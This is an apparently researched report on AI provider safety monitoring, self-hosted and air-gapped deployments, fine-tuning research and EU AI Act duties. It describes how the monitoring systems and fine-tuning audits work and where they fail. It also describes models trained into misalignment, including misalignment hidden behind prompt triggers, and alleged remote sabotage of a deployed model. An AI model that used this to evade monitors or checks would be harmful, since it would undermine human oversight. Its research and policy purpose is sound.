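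Anthropic announced that plan on 1 September as Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable with zero data retention. *AWS adds Claude Fable 5.1 to Bedrock & AWS platform* (Mitchell, 2026) describes an "aws_review" setting, introduced in September, under which Amazon's staff, rather than Anthropic's, may review the text.

EFS opened as a public beta in late November. It lets businesses keep prompts and responses in cloud storage they control, at Amazon or Google. Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, described this as keeping them on their own servers. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the 30-day rule still applied to everyone else in early December, including for the new Fable 5.2.

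### How the two systems work

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes how Private Safety Processing works. Suppose a law firm uses an OpenAI model with it. The firm keeps its prompts and answers in storage it controls, and OpenAI's automated systems examine related requests together. If they find a likely problem, OpenAI receives the category and severity of the activity, but not the text. The firm gets the full alert and investigates using its own records. OpenAI can act on this information, and if the firm wants to appeal, it can choose to show OpenAI the text.

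In a second version, Private Retention, OpenAI stores the text in encrypted form. In its August announcement, OpenAI promised that customers would control the keys and its staff would have no copies. OpenAI may keep flagged content and a sample of requests for automated review.

EFS also lets the law firm keep its records in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of the firm's traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as a leaked password or attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. When they find something, they create a "Safety Case", which the firm's security team can collect from its storage or feed into its existing security software. The case contains no prompts or answers, so the team has to look those up itself.

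Anthropic runs the analysis for customers of its own API. On Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Claude, the cloud company runs it and the data stays within that company's systems. According to Pogorelec, neither Anthropic's nor the cloud company's staff can read the conversations.

| | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Where the text is kept | Customer's storage, or OpenAI's in encrypted form | Customer's cloud storage |
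| Who runs the automated analysis | OpenAI | Anthropic or the cloud company |
| What the customer receives | A full alert | A Safety Case without prompts or answers |
| What the provider receives | Category and severity | Unstated in Anthropic's announcement |
| Who investigates | Customer | Customer |

Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but customers pay their cloud company to store and move the data. They also lose some features. Under EFS with zero retention, customers can't submit new batch jobs (large sets of requests to be processed later) through Anthropic's API. Customers who use their own encryption keys can't use structured outputs, the feature that makes a model follow a fixed data format, with covered models.

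Both companies strongly limit human review by default, but neither promises that no one will ever read a customer's content. US law requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so it keeps flagged images for manual review even under zero data retention. OpenAI may also, after written notice, make a model ineligible for zero retention for a particular customer. Its staff may then read content that the classifiers flag if doing so is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

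### What customers still have to trust

Popular AI fairly objected that a mandatory copy still exists when it is moved to the customer's cloud. A law firm that previously left no record of its prompts now has a month of records to protect, and a thief or an opponent in court could try to get them. Having custody of the records helps the firm control who sees them, but the firm must still keep them for as long as they are needed for monitoring.

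The customer also has to trust the software that reads the text. Sai Deep Tetali, an OpenAI engineer who leads work on private infrastructure, suggests confidential computing and attestation as part of the solution, and argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that they can give stronger guarantees than a written policy. These tools, which protect the provider's weights from the customer when a model runs on the customer's premises, would here protect the customer's text from the provider.

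Tetali also lists unsolved problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Appeals could be especially awkward. If OpenAI suspends a security firm because of a category and a severity score, the firm may have to reveal confidential work to prove that it was doing its job. If it refuses, OpenAI has little basis for changing its decision.

The problem is worse when the customer is the wrongdoer. Sending alerts to the customer works well against a thief with a stolen password, a dishonest employee or an agent that has exceeded its instructions, because the customer wants to stop them. But a fraudulent company would learn from the alerts what the monitor had caught, and could change its methods. OpenAI at least learns the category and severity. Anthropic's announcement describes alerts that go directly to the customer and doesn't explain what Anthropic could do if the customer ignored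 them.

Both providers reduce this risk by limiting the service to eligible customers. That should exclude most criminals, who would struggle to impersonate a customer such as a large bank. But the system then relies partly on choosing trustworthy customers and partly on monitoring them.

### What customers managed to change

The customers got their way on who stores the text and who reads it, but they didn't persuade Anthropic to give up analysis across requests. Anthropic's safety argument was for keeping records long enough to compare them, and Anthropic didn't need to hold the records itself for that, as OpenAI's design showed. It could therefore concede custody without abandoning its reason for the rule.

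The temporary exemption was a larger concession on safety. Anthropic had called retention essential for detecting sophisticated attacks, then let eligible customers use Fable without it from September. On AWS the exemption covers internal use and runs until 31 December 2026, according to HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*. Until then, these customers' requests are presumably checked only one at a time, unless they have already moved to EFS. Anthropic may have judged these customers unlikely to misuse the model, but someone who stole one of their passwords would face the same limited checks.

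It's hard to say how much customers and OpenAI each contributed to the change. Anthropic's plan became public one day after OpenAI's preview, which suggests that OpenAI had some influence. But Anthropic said it had designed EFS with more than 100 customers, and it is unlikely to have done that in 12 days. Pressure from customers probably started the work, and competition may have hurried the announcement.

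The customers Anthropic had talked to included a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Wells Fargo's security chief, Munish Kumar Sharma, said the bank had helped shape the safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. A small company with the same objection had less influence and may not qualify for the safeguards.

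### Which powers survive on a customer's premises

In all of these arrangements, the model still runs in a cloud. When it runs on the customer's premises instead, the provider can lose some of its powers and keep others.

| Arrangement | Who can see misuse | Who can correct the model | Who can cut off access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own API | Provider, within its data terms | Provider | Provider, down to one account |
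| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | AWS, within its data terms | Anthropic supplies a fix, AWS installs it | AWS, including at Anthropic's request |
| Claude in an AI Factory | Customer; AWS's role is undisclosed | Anthropic supplies a fix, AWS installs it | AWS |
| Gemini on GDC, connected | Customer; prompts stay on site | Google | Google, for the whole server |
| Gemini on GDC, air-gapped | Whoever runs the site | Google supplies a fix, somebody carries it in | Whoever runs the site |
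| Readable weights | Whoever runs the model | Whoever runs the model | Whoever runs the model |

Providers can often still shut off a self-hosted model remotely. Google's connected servers stop running Gemini if they lose contact with Google for more than half an hour, and AWS operates every AI Factory. But a provider that can't see individual requests can only ask the customer to deal with a suspected user or cut off the whole customer. Few providers would cut off a hospital because one employee may have misused the model, unless they had very strong evidence.

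The provider can also still fix problems wherever it or a cloud company manages the software, but only once it learns of them. If a bank's employees discover a new way around Claude's safeguards and nobody reports it, Anthropic may not learn of it until someone tries the same method on Anthropic's own service.

### Fable inside an AI Factory

Claude in AI Factories is the hardest case to classify, because the sellers make two promises that are hard to reconcile. According to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2026), model providers have no access to customer content in AI Factories. But some AI Factories offer Fable, and Anthropic's documentation applies the 30-day rule wherever covered models are offered. The rule applies even in GovCloud, the part of AWS reserved for American government work, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's new frontier model is now available*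 (2026).

Neither AWS nor Anthropic appears to have disclosed whether, or how, they monitor Fable inside an AI Factory. There are at least three possibilities:

- AWS could keep the text on site for 30 days and let its own staff review flagged conversations. Anthropic would still have no access. But this fits poorly with Wheatley's report that workloads are inaccessible to AWS as well.
- AWS could run EFS on site, with the customer's staff investigating the alerts. This fits the promises best.
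- Anthropic could exempt AI Factories and rely on its choice of customers and countries.

The second possibility seems most likely, because AWS already operates EFS for Bedrock, and AI Factories use Bedrock. But storage could be a problem, because EFS customers on AWS keep their records in Amazon S3. An AI Factory includes one type of S3 storage on site, while ordinary S3 runs in AWS's regions. If EFS needs ordinary S3, the customer's prompts would have to leave the building, which would defeat the purpose of installing the model there.

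*AWS Brings Claude On Premises Through AI Factories* (KBY Technologies, 2026) suggests asking AWS which logs, metrics or other telemetry leave the premises and where they go. A buyer of Fable should also ask who reads flagged text, and whether Anthropic receives even the category of that text or a count of flags. The buyer should get the answers in the contract.

The 30-day rule doesn't cover Opus, Sonnet or Haiku, so a customer that uses only those models may face no monitoring across requests. OpenAI's models are also due in AI Factories, but the company designed Private Safety Processing for its API customers and hasn't said publicly whether it will work in another company's building.

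### Air-gapped sites

The provider can't receive alerts from an air-gapped site or send it fixes over a network. It must rely on protections delivered with the model, such as the model's training to refuse dangerous requests and any classifiers that run on the same machines. The customer can also keep its own logs and have its security staff examine them, much as it would under EFS.

The delay in fixing flaws matters most. Suppose researchers discover that a certain phrase makes a model ignore its safeguards. A provider that hosts the model might block the phrase the same day. At an air-gapped site, the phrase keeps working until somebody brings in and installs an update, which the site's managers may want to test for weeks first.

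Isolation reduces some dangers, because criminals on the internet can't reach the model and an agent that goes wrong can't attack computers outside the network. That leaves people with authorised access, whom a military or intelligence site has probably vetted. But an insider can still leave with instructions for a weapon, memorised or on paper. And if the organisation itself misuses the model, nobody outside will see it.

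### Anthropic and the Pentagon's closed networks

In 2026, a US court heard opposing accounts of what a supplier can do on a classified network. Anthropic had supplied models to the US government's classified networks since June 2024. It then fell out with the Defense Department because it wouldn't accept the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

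The government argued in a filing that Anthropic might "attempt to disable its technology" or alter the model's behaviour before or during military operations if the company thought its limits had been crossed (Engadget, *Defense Department says Anthropic poses 'unacceptable risk' to national security*). A model that stops working in the middle of an operation could be worse for a commander than no model.

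Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, replied in March that the company had no back door or remote kill switch. Its staff couldn't log in to the department's systems to change a running model, according to LLMBase's *Anthropic Claude Sabotage Claims Disputed in Court Filing* (2026). Newsday reported that Anthropic repeated the argument on 22 April in a 96-page filing to the federal appeals court in Washington. According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the company also said it couldn't see how the department used Claude, and noted that the Pentagon could test models before deploying them.

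The two accounts partly address different risks. Anthropic was mainly describing a model already running on a network it couldn't reach, and its claim is plausible in that case. The government was also worried about changes made to the model before it was deployed. Testing should reveal a model that refuses ordinary military work, but it might miss one that behaves differently only in rare circumstances, since nobody can try every prompt. The filings record the arguments of two parties with an obvious interest in their own versions, and they don't include an independent inspection of the system.

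Anthropic would still have one form of influence, because it could refuse to supply the next model. The department could keep using the old one, but at the current pace of development it would fall behind within months. That delay would give it time to find another supplier. OpenAI had already agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label*.

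The argument that helped Anthropic in court is a problem for anyone relying on the company to prevent misuse. If Anthropic can't see how the military uses Claude, it can't tell whether the military respects its limits on surveillance and weapons. It has to depend on the contract, the customer's oversight and insiders willing to report a breach. That may help explain why the two sides fought so hard over the contract's terms.

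## How fine-tuning changes a model's safety

Monitoring tells a provider how people use a model, but fine-tuning changes the model itself. The safeguards are not a separate program. The developer trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, and the results of that training sit in the same weights as everything else the model learned. Further training can therefore change them, in at least three ways:

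- Training on harmless data can wear down the safeguards.
- Training on bad examples from one narrow field can make the model behave badly in many others.
- Someone can deliberately train the safeguards away.

An honest customer can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards or teach it bad behaviour. Checking who the customer is doesn't prevent that.

### What harmless training does to safeguards

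Soon after OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested how training on ordinary data affected its safety. They fine-tuned the model on Alpaca, a public set of about 52,000 everyday instructions and answers, and separately on Dolly, a smaller set of the same kind. They did the same with Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat. Each run went through the data once.

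They then gave every model 330 harmful requests in 11 categories and had GPT-4 score the answers from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of answers that got the worst score.

| Model and training data | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

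After training on Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave fully harmful answers to about 105 of the 330 requests, up from 18. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget some of its safety training as it learns something else, or that training it to be more helpful may conflict with its training to refuse. Safeguards weakened unevenly, with malware and fraud among the weakest categories. Llama-2 also became less safe when the researchers changed its weights in larger steps or used fewer examples per step, so a customer's choice of settings affects safety.

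Both datasets teach a model to follow all sorts of instructions, so training on a narrower task, such as returning an insurer's claim codes, might do less damage, or more. The results are also three years old, but newer work has found the same kind of effect. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in their own experiments that entirely harmless examples could weaken the safeguards of open-weight models. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) also found that harmless tuning made open-weight models more likely to give harmful answers, with little loss of ability.

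Results for larger models are more mixed. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned four of them on secure computer code, which ought to be harmless. They asked each model eight open-ended questions 30 times and scored the answers from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better behaviour. Qwen3, a Chinese open-weight model, fell from 93.1 to 82.1, and its successor Qwen3.5 fell from 88.8 to 83.5. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 didn't get worse.

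Fine-tuning could still have made OpenAI's two GPT models less likely to refuse harmful requests, even if they behaved well otherwise. The eight questions test how a model behaves when nobody asks it for anything harmful, whereas Qi and colleagues tested whether it refuses harmful requests. The training differed too, because OpenAI's service adjusted all the weights, while the Qwen models were trained with adapters on another platform.

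### Bad behaviour learned from narrow data

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that GPT-4o misbehaved on questions unrelated to code after they tuned it on insecure code. The training data contained about 6,000 requests for help with Python, each paired with an answer that had a security flaw and didn't mention it. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the tuned model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment because the bad behaviour went far beyond anything in the training data.

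The researchers also trained models on two control datasets. One had the same requests but secure answers. In the other, the user asked for the same flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class about security. Neither control produced the broad misbehaviour, so the flawed code was not enough by itself to cause it. The misbehaviour seemed to depend on the assistant giving the code to a user who hadn't asked for flawed code and didn't know it was flawed.

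The tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions that the researchers had selected afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. The lower figure is fairer because nobody picked those questions for their results, but it would still be far too high for a customer-service chatbot.

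Later experiments confirmed the effect in GPT-4o and found a larger one in GPT-4.1. On Costa and Vicente's scale, training on the insecure code lowered GPT-4o's score from 93.2 to 67.7 and GPT-4.1's from 93.3 to 41.9. The two Qwen models fell to 61.0 and 53.5. None of the four lost a detectable amount of general knowledge, so a customer who tested only the model's competence could easily miss the change.

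Not every model reacts this way. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open-weight models on the same kind of data, each twice with different random starting conditions. Only two misbehaved both times, and each had more than 200 billion weights. One of them, DeepSeek-V3.1, had to complete a sentence about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust. The version trained on secure code described ending the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun.

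Other kinds of bad data can still misalign smaller models, however. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) cite an experiment in which a model with 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers 40% of the time. They also produced the effect in GPT-4o by training it on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on wrong car maintenance advice, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, so someone who only skims the training file could miss harmful errors.

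### Why narrow training spreads

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into a large number of features, many of which people can recognise. They picked out the features that had become more active after fine-tuning, then strengthened or weakened them to see how the model's behaviour changed.

One feature controlled the misbehaviour more than any other. It was normally most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the badly tuned versions behave better.

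This suggests that fine-tuning can make a nasty character more active in the model, and that the character's other habits then show up in conversations about other things. A model learns to imitate many characters, including nasty ones, from the text it first trains on. Secretly sabotaging users fits a nasty character better than a helpful one, so making that character more active is an easy way for the model to match the fine-tuning examples.

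The evidence is fairly strong, because changing the feature changed the behaviour in both directions. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar features in four open-weight models (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026). They searched a million web documents for text that activates these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

It is probably only part of the explanation. Costa and Vicente had models play 100 different characters and answer each question ten times. After training on insecure code, the models gave more extreme and less consistent answers, as if they had become worse at playing characters in general. Harmless training also made answers less consistent, though less so. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity before tuning partly predicts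 which questions it will answer badly afterwards. A provider might one day use this to warn customers before fine-tuning starts.

### Remedies, and how they can hide the problem

The simplest remedy is to stop training sooner. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and found that it usually learned the task before it began to misbehave. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task by step 8 of 40, when its behaviour was still normal. In five of the seven runs that went wrong, stopping early prevented the misbehaviour and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned. They couldn't get early copies of GPT-4o, so they made the training steps much smaller instead. This removed about three quarters of the misalignment with almost no loss in task performance.

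Fine-tuning on good examples can also reverse misalignment. Wang and colleagues started with a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. Training it on about 120 examples of secure code eliminated almost all of its misaligned answers. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well, even though it was unrelated to code.

A customer can also check the training data, and doesn't need to catch every mistake. In the same study, GPT-4o began to misbehave noticeably when 75% of the code examples were insecure, or when 25% of the health advice was wrong. The toxic-persona feature was already becoming more active at 5%, before ordinary tests found anything. OpenAI could use that rise as an early warning, but its customers can't see inside a closed model to measure it.

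Dubiński and colleagues have since shown that some of these remedies can hide the problem. They trained GPT-4o on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversations. On the usual questions, it gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. When they asked the same questions but told the model to put its answer in a code template, the rate was 22.3%, and for GPT-4.1 it was 31.2%. The misaligned behaviour had become tied to prompts that resembled the insecure code in the training data.

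Repairing the model afterwards worked better. After a GPT-4o tuned only on insecure code was trained on 10,000 good examples, the rate with the template was only 0.41%, though still about ten times the rate without it.

The teaching examples from the original experiment were less harmless than they had seemed. GPT-4.1 trained on them behaved well on ordinary questions, but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question came with a note about preparing class materials. Models trained on secure code didn't do this. Tests of a tuned model should therefore include prompts that resemble its training data, because remaining problems are most likely to appear on those prompts and customers will mostly send prompts like them.

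### Whether current models have these problems

People outside the companies know little about how fine-tuning changes the safety of the best closed models of late 2026. The newest closed model in the experiments above is GPT-4.1, from April 2025, and the newest open-weight models are from the Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 series. None of these studies fine-tuned GPT-5 or a later OpenAI model, a recent Claude, or a Gemini 3 model.

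For OpenAI's models, the reason is lack of access. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash but not GPT-5, because OpenAI's platform didn't offer fine-tuning for it. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (October 2026) still fine-tuned only GPT-4.1 and examined newer models, including Claude Fable, as released.

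Predicting how fine-tuning will affect newer models from results on older ones is risky. Developers may have strengthened safeguards since 2025, but Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more likely to develop emergent misalignment, and that the models that behaved best before fine-tuning tended to worsen the most. Even GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, released within a year of each other, gave quite different results. OpenAI has presumably tested fine-tuned versions of GPT-5, since it gave selected customers access to them.

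### What a provider can check

Some people will want to remove a model's safeguards. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) reports that researchers have shown fine-tuning can do this to closed models despite the providers' screening. A provider can try to stop them by screening the training data, adding its own data, testing the tuned model or investigating the whole fine-tuning job.

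Screening means checking the customer's training file before the job starts, usually with an automated filter. These filters vary widely in quality. In 2023, Qi and colleagues ran 100 plainly harmful answers through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flagged 21. GPT-4 flagged all 100 when told to judge them against the usage policy. A better filter would help, but training on harmless data can also weaken a model's safety, and a filter would find nothing to flag in that data. Screening also requires the provider's software to process the customer's data, and the companies that most want to tune a model often have the most confidential data.

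The provider can also mix examples of proper refusals into the customer's data. Qi and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Alpaca:

| Safety examples added | Harmful answers after tuning |
|---|---|
| None | 31.8% |
| 250 | 21.8% |
| 500 | 19.7% |
| 1,000 | 22.1% |

Adding 250 safety examples undid much of the damage, and adding more made little difference. The tuned model's rate of harmful answers stayed well above the original 5.5%. Safety examples helped much more against deliberately harmful data, where they cut the rate from 91.8% to a still high 23.0%. The approach needs few examples and no work from the customer, so it seems worth using alongside other defences.

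Testing a model after fine-tuning catches some harm, whatever caused it. OpenAI already tests tuned models in 13 categories before customers may use them. But a fixed set of questions can miss behaviour that appears only with certain kinds of prompt, as Dubiński and colleagues found.

### Auditing agents

Egler and colleagues tried to get round this with an AI agent that investigates each fine-tuning job much as a human inspector would. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4, had access to the training data, the original model and the tuned one. It could read examples, get a summary of the whole dataset, and compare both models' answers to the same question. It could also run the 330 harmful requests from Qi and colleagues' study, either unchanged or adapted to what it had found in the data. It then gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10.

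The agent audited eight maliciously tuned GPT models and five harmless ones, 20 separate times each. Ordinary content filters had missed all eight attacks. The table shows the share of malicious jobs the agent caught, by what it could use and how many false alarms the provider would accept.

| What the agent could use | No false alarms | 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, unchanged | 0.6% | 19.4% |
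| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% |
| Training data and questions to both models | 5.6% | 20.3% |
| The same, plus harmful requests adapted to the job | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| All the tools | 6.2% | 56.2% |
| Ten audits with data and questions, reviewed by another agent | 49.4% | 50.7% |

With all its tools, the agent caught a little over half of the attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate. It caught each of the eight attacks at least some of the time. The largest improvement came from adapting the harmful requests to the fine-tuning job, which a fixed test can't do.

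The false-alarm figures are rough. Each row rests on only 100 audits of harmless models, so 1% is a single audit. The researchers also chose difficult harmless cases, such as a model trained on Kashmiri, a language with little training data. Some of the alarms were arguably correct. The Kashmiri model sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, and Alpaca was counted as harmless even though it can weaken safeguards. Another dataset counted as harmless contained the insecure code for teaching, which later turned out to affect GPT-4.1.

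When attacks are rare, most flagged jobs can be honest even if the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose a provider receives 100,000 jobs a year and 100 are malicious. At the rates in the table, the agent would flag about 56 of the malicious jobs and 999 honest ones, so about one flagged job in 19 would be an attack. Banning every flagged customer would be unreasonable, but people could review the roughly 1,000 flagged jobs, which they couldn't do for all 100,000.

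Egler and colleagues conclude that attacks could still often succeed and that the agent isn't ready for everyday use. A newer model would probably do better than Sonnet 4, which came out in May 2025, but attackers have newer models too. Li and colleagues' experiments also suggest that a provider shouldn't rely on a single defence, because one that works at one stage of tuning rarely stops attacks at another.

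### How TamperBench measures resistance

Ideally, developers would build safeguards that survive fine-tuning without monitoring. Many researchers report progress on this, but their results are hard to compare because they used different tests. Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to run the same tests on every model. It covers open-weight models, where the person changing the model has full access to the weights.

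The tests use nine ways of changing a model, including harmless tuning. For each one, the software tries 40 different settings and measures two things after each try. It scores how harmful the model's answers to dangerous requests are, from 0 to 1, and it checks the model's general knowledge with 560 exam questions. The result is the worst harmfulness score among the versions that remain competent:

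result = the highest S(h) for which U(h) ≥ 0.9 × U₀

Here h is a choice of settings, S(h) is the harmfulness score, U(h) is the share of exam questions the changed model gets right, and U₀ is the share the original got right. The condition is there because careless tuning can damage a model so badly that, even if it agrees to a harmful request, it probably can't help much. When the researchers ignored the condition, Qwen3-8B's exam score fell from 59% to 18% in one case.

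All 21 models failed, including five with added defences, and the worst score for each was above 0.74. These models had at most 8 billion weights, but separate, shorter tests on two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion, gave similar results. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average was 0.85 across the malicious changes and 0.35 across the harmless ones. An ordinary customer would probably do less damage than the 0.35 suggests, because that figure comes from the worst of 40 settings.

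The defences that helped tended to weaken the model's abilities too much. TAR, for example, lowered the worst harmfulness score for Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 0.12, but also reduced the model's exam score from about 45% to 18%. Defences worked better against a weaker attack that used short training and only 2% harmful data. With careful adjustment, a defence called Booster cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07.

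### Is closed tuning safer than open weights?

The usual argument for closed tuning is that the provider stays in control. It can read the training data, limit the training, test the result and refuse to release it. If researchers later discover a new problem, the provider can retest every tuned model and switch off the ones that have it. Nobody can do any of this once people have downloaded the weights. Hossain and colleagues similarly say that defences during or after tuning need somebody in central control.

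TamperBench gives the argument some support, because some defences can withstand its weaker attack. A provider that screens data and limits the length of training can force an attacker into something closer to that attack, but someone who has downloaded a model can train it on anything for as long as they like.

If the provider's checks miss a malicious job, the provider can revoke the model once monitoring catches the misuse, but the attacker keeps the answers already received. Still, the attacker needs an account and a means of payment, and leaves a record. Closed tuning is clearly better for an honest customer whose model has lost some safeguards unnoticed, because the provider can find the damage and offer a repaired version.

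The model's capability matters at least as much. If a closed model is about as capable as the best open-weight ones, letting customers tune it adds little danger, because an attacker could more easily download an open model. If it is far more capable, the provider's checks may be all that stops an attacker from gaining abilities unavailable elsewhere, and catching half of the attacks isn't good enough. Google has recently opened only its smaller Gemini models to general tuning, and OpenAI offers GPT-5 tuning only by invitation. These limits are reassuring, though both companies may have had commercial reasons for them.

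So closed tuning is probably safer than publishing the same model's weights, though not necessarily safer than offering no tuning. Withdrawing tuning removes one way to attack the model, but some customers will move to open-weight models that no provider checks.

### What outside researchers lose

OpenAI's withdrawal also takes a tool away from safety researchers. Betley and colleagues used OpenAI's service to tune GPT-4o from outside the company, and Dubiński and colleagues, Costa and Vicente, and Egler and colleagues used it too. The service let them test how a leading company's model responded to training without seeing its weights.

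New research groups can no longer run these experiments on OpenAI's platform, and a group that paused between projects may also have lost access. Once OpenAI shuts down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in January 2027, nobody outside the company will be able to repeat the experiments there.

Open-weight models can replace OpenAI's fine-tuning service for much of this research. Researchers have reproduced the main emergent misalignment result in DeepSeek and Qwen. Open-weight models are better for studying how emergent misalignment happens, because researchers can look inside them, which OpenAI's service never allowed, and can keep the exact version they studied.

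They can't show whether a particular closed model has the problem, though. The teaching examples had almost no effect on GPT-4o but a clear effect on GPT-4.1, so a result from one model may not hold for its successor, let alone another company's model. OpenAI never opened GPT-5 to general tuning, so this gap existed before the withdrawal. Outsiders could now run such tests on Google's newer Flash models. For OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models, the public mostly has to rely on what the companies choose to test and publish. The two companies could give vetted researchers access without reopening the service to everyone.

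OpenAI hasn't given safety as a reason for the withdrawal. Its email to developers cited better instruction-following, the lower cost of prompting and falling demand. Its deprecations page and the part of the notice that a customer quoted in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability* list the dates for fine-tuning without giving a reason.

OpenAI certainly knew about the risk. In 2025, Wang and colleagues warned that someone could use a developer's fine-tuning service to make a model misaligned. But OpenAI went on to test GPT-5 fine-tuning with dozens of customers that autumn, and when it announced the service's withdrawal, it let active customers keep training models for another eight months. OpenAI would probably have closed the service faster if it had considered it dangerous.

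## Who is legally responsible for a self-hosted or modified model

A provider that trains, hosts and tunes its own model can't blame another company when the model causes harm. Self-hosting and fine-tuning divide that work among several companies. A developer might license a closed model to a hospital in Spain, a cloud company might run it in the hospital's building, and a software firm might train it further on medical notes. If the model then does something dangerous, each company can blame the others.

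The EU's AI Act and three American state laws place most of their duties on the original developer. This works fairly well for a copy that the developer or its cloud partner still controls, but less well once someone else can change the weights.

### Who counts as the provider in the EU

The AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks, separately from the products companies build with them. Only the provider has duties for the model itself. The provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and supplies it in the EU under its own name.

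Providers must document the model, inform companies that build on it, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

A developer keeps these duties when a customer hosts the model. The European Commission (2025) lists copying a model onto a customer's infrastructure as one way of placing it on the EU market, alongside offering it through an API. For a model with systemic risk, the duties last for the model's whole life and cover the security of its physical infrastructure where appropriate. If a German bank hosts Anthropic's weights, the physical security of the bank's server room is therefore probably Anthropic's legal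 concern as well as the bank's.

The hospital has much less to do. According to the European Commission, an employer that gives its staff licences for a model already on the EU market is not the model's provider and doesn't have to check that the model complies.

### How much tuning makes a new provider

The EU AI Act recognises that fine-tuning can produce a new model, but doesn't define when. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the new version only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into training the original.

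A common estimate of training compute is:

operations = 6 × weights × training tokens

For each token, training takes roughly two operations per weight to calculate the output and four to work out how the weights should change. Say the software firm tunes a model with a trillion weights on 100 million tokens of medical notes:

6 × 10¹² × 10⁸ = 6 × 10²⁰ operations

If the original training took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the firm has used 0.002% as much. The firm would have to train on about 1.7 trillion tokens, nearly 17,000 times as many as it has used, to reach the threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

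Developers of closed models often keep their training compute secret. A firm that can't find out or estimate the figure may instead use a fixed threshold of a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ FLOP for others. In the example, the firm would still need to train on about 560 billion tokens to reach the threshold.

Even unusually large projects fall well short. Harvey's custom legal model used the equivalent of 10 billion tokens. Training a trillion-weight model on that many would take 0.2% of the compute used in the example's original training. Meltemi, the Greek model, has about 7 billion weights, and its developers trained it on about 40 billion tokens, including both Greek and English text. This took roughly 1.7 × 10²¹ operations, about 5% of the lower fixed threshold.

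A company could pass the threshold gradually by tuning the same model repeatedly. The guidelines don't specify whether to add the rounds together, so *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, advises companies to keep a running total.

The rule appears to be unchanged. The Commission still stated it in an online FAQ in April 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes the EU's July amendments to the Act and mentions no change to the treatment of modifiers. Mayer Brown dates the guidelines to 2026, but the Commission's page gives 18 July 2025.

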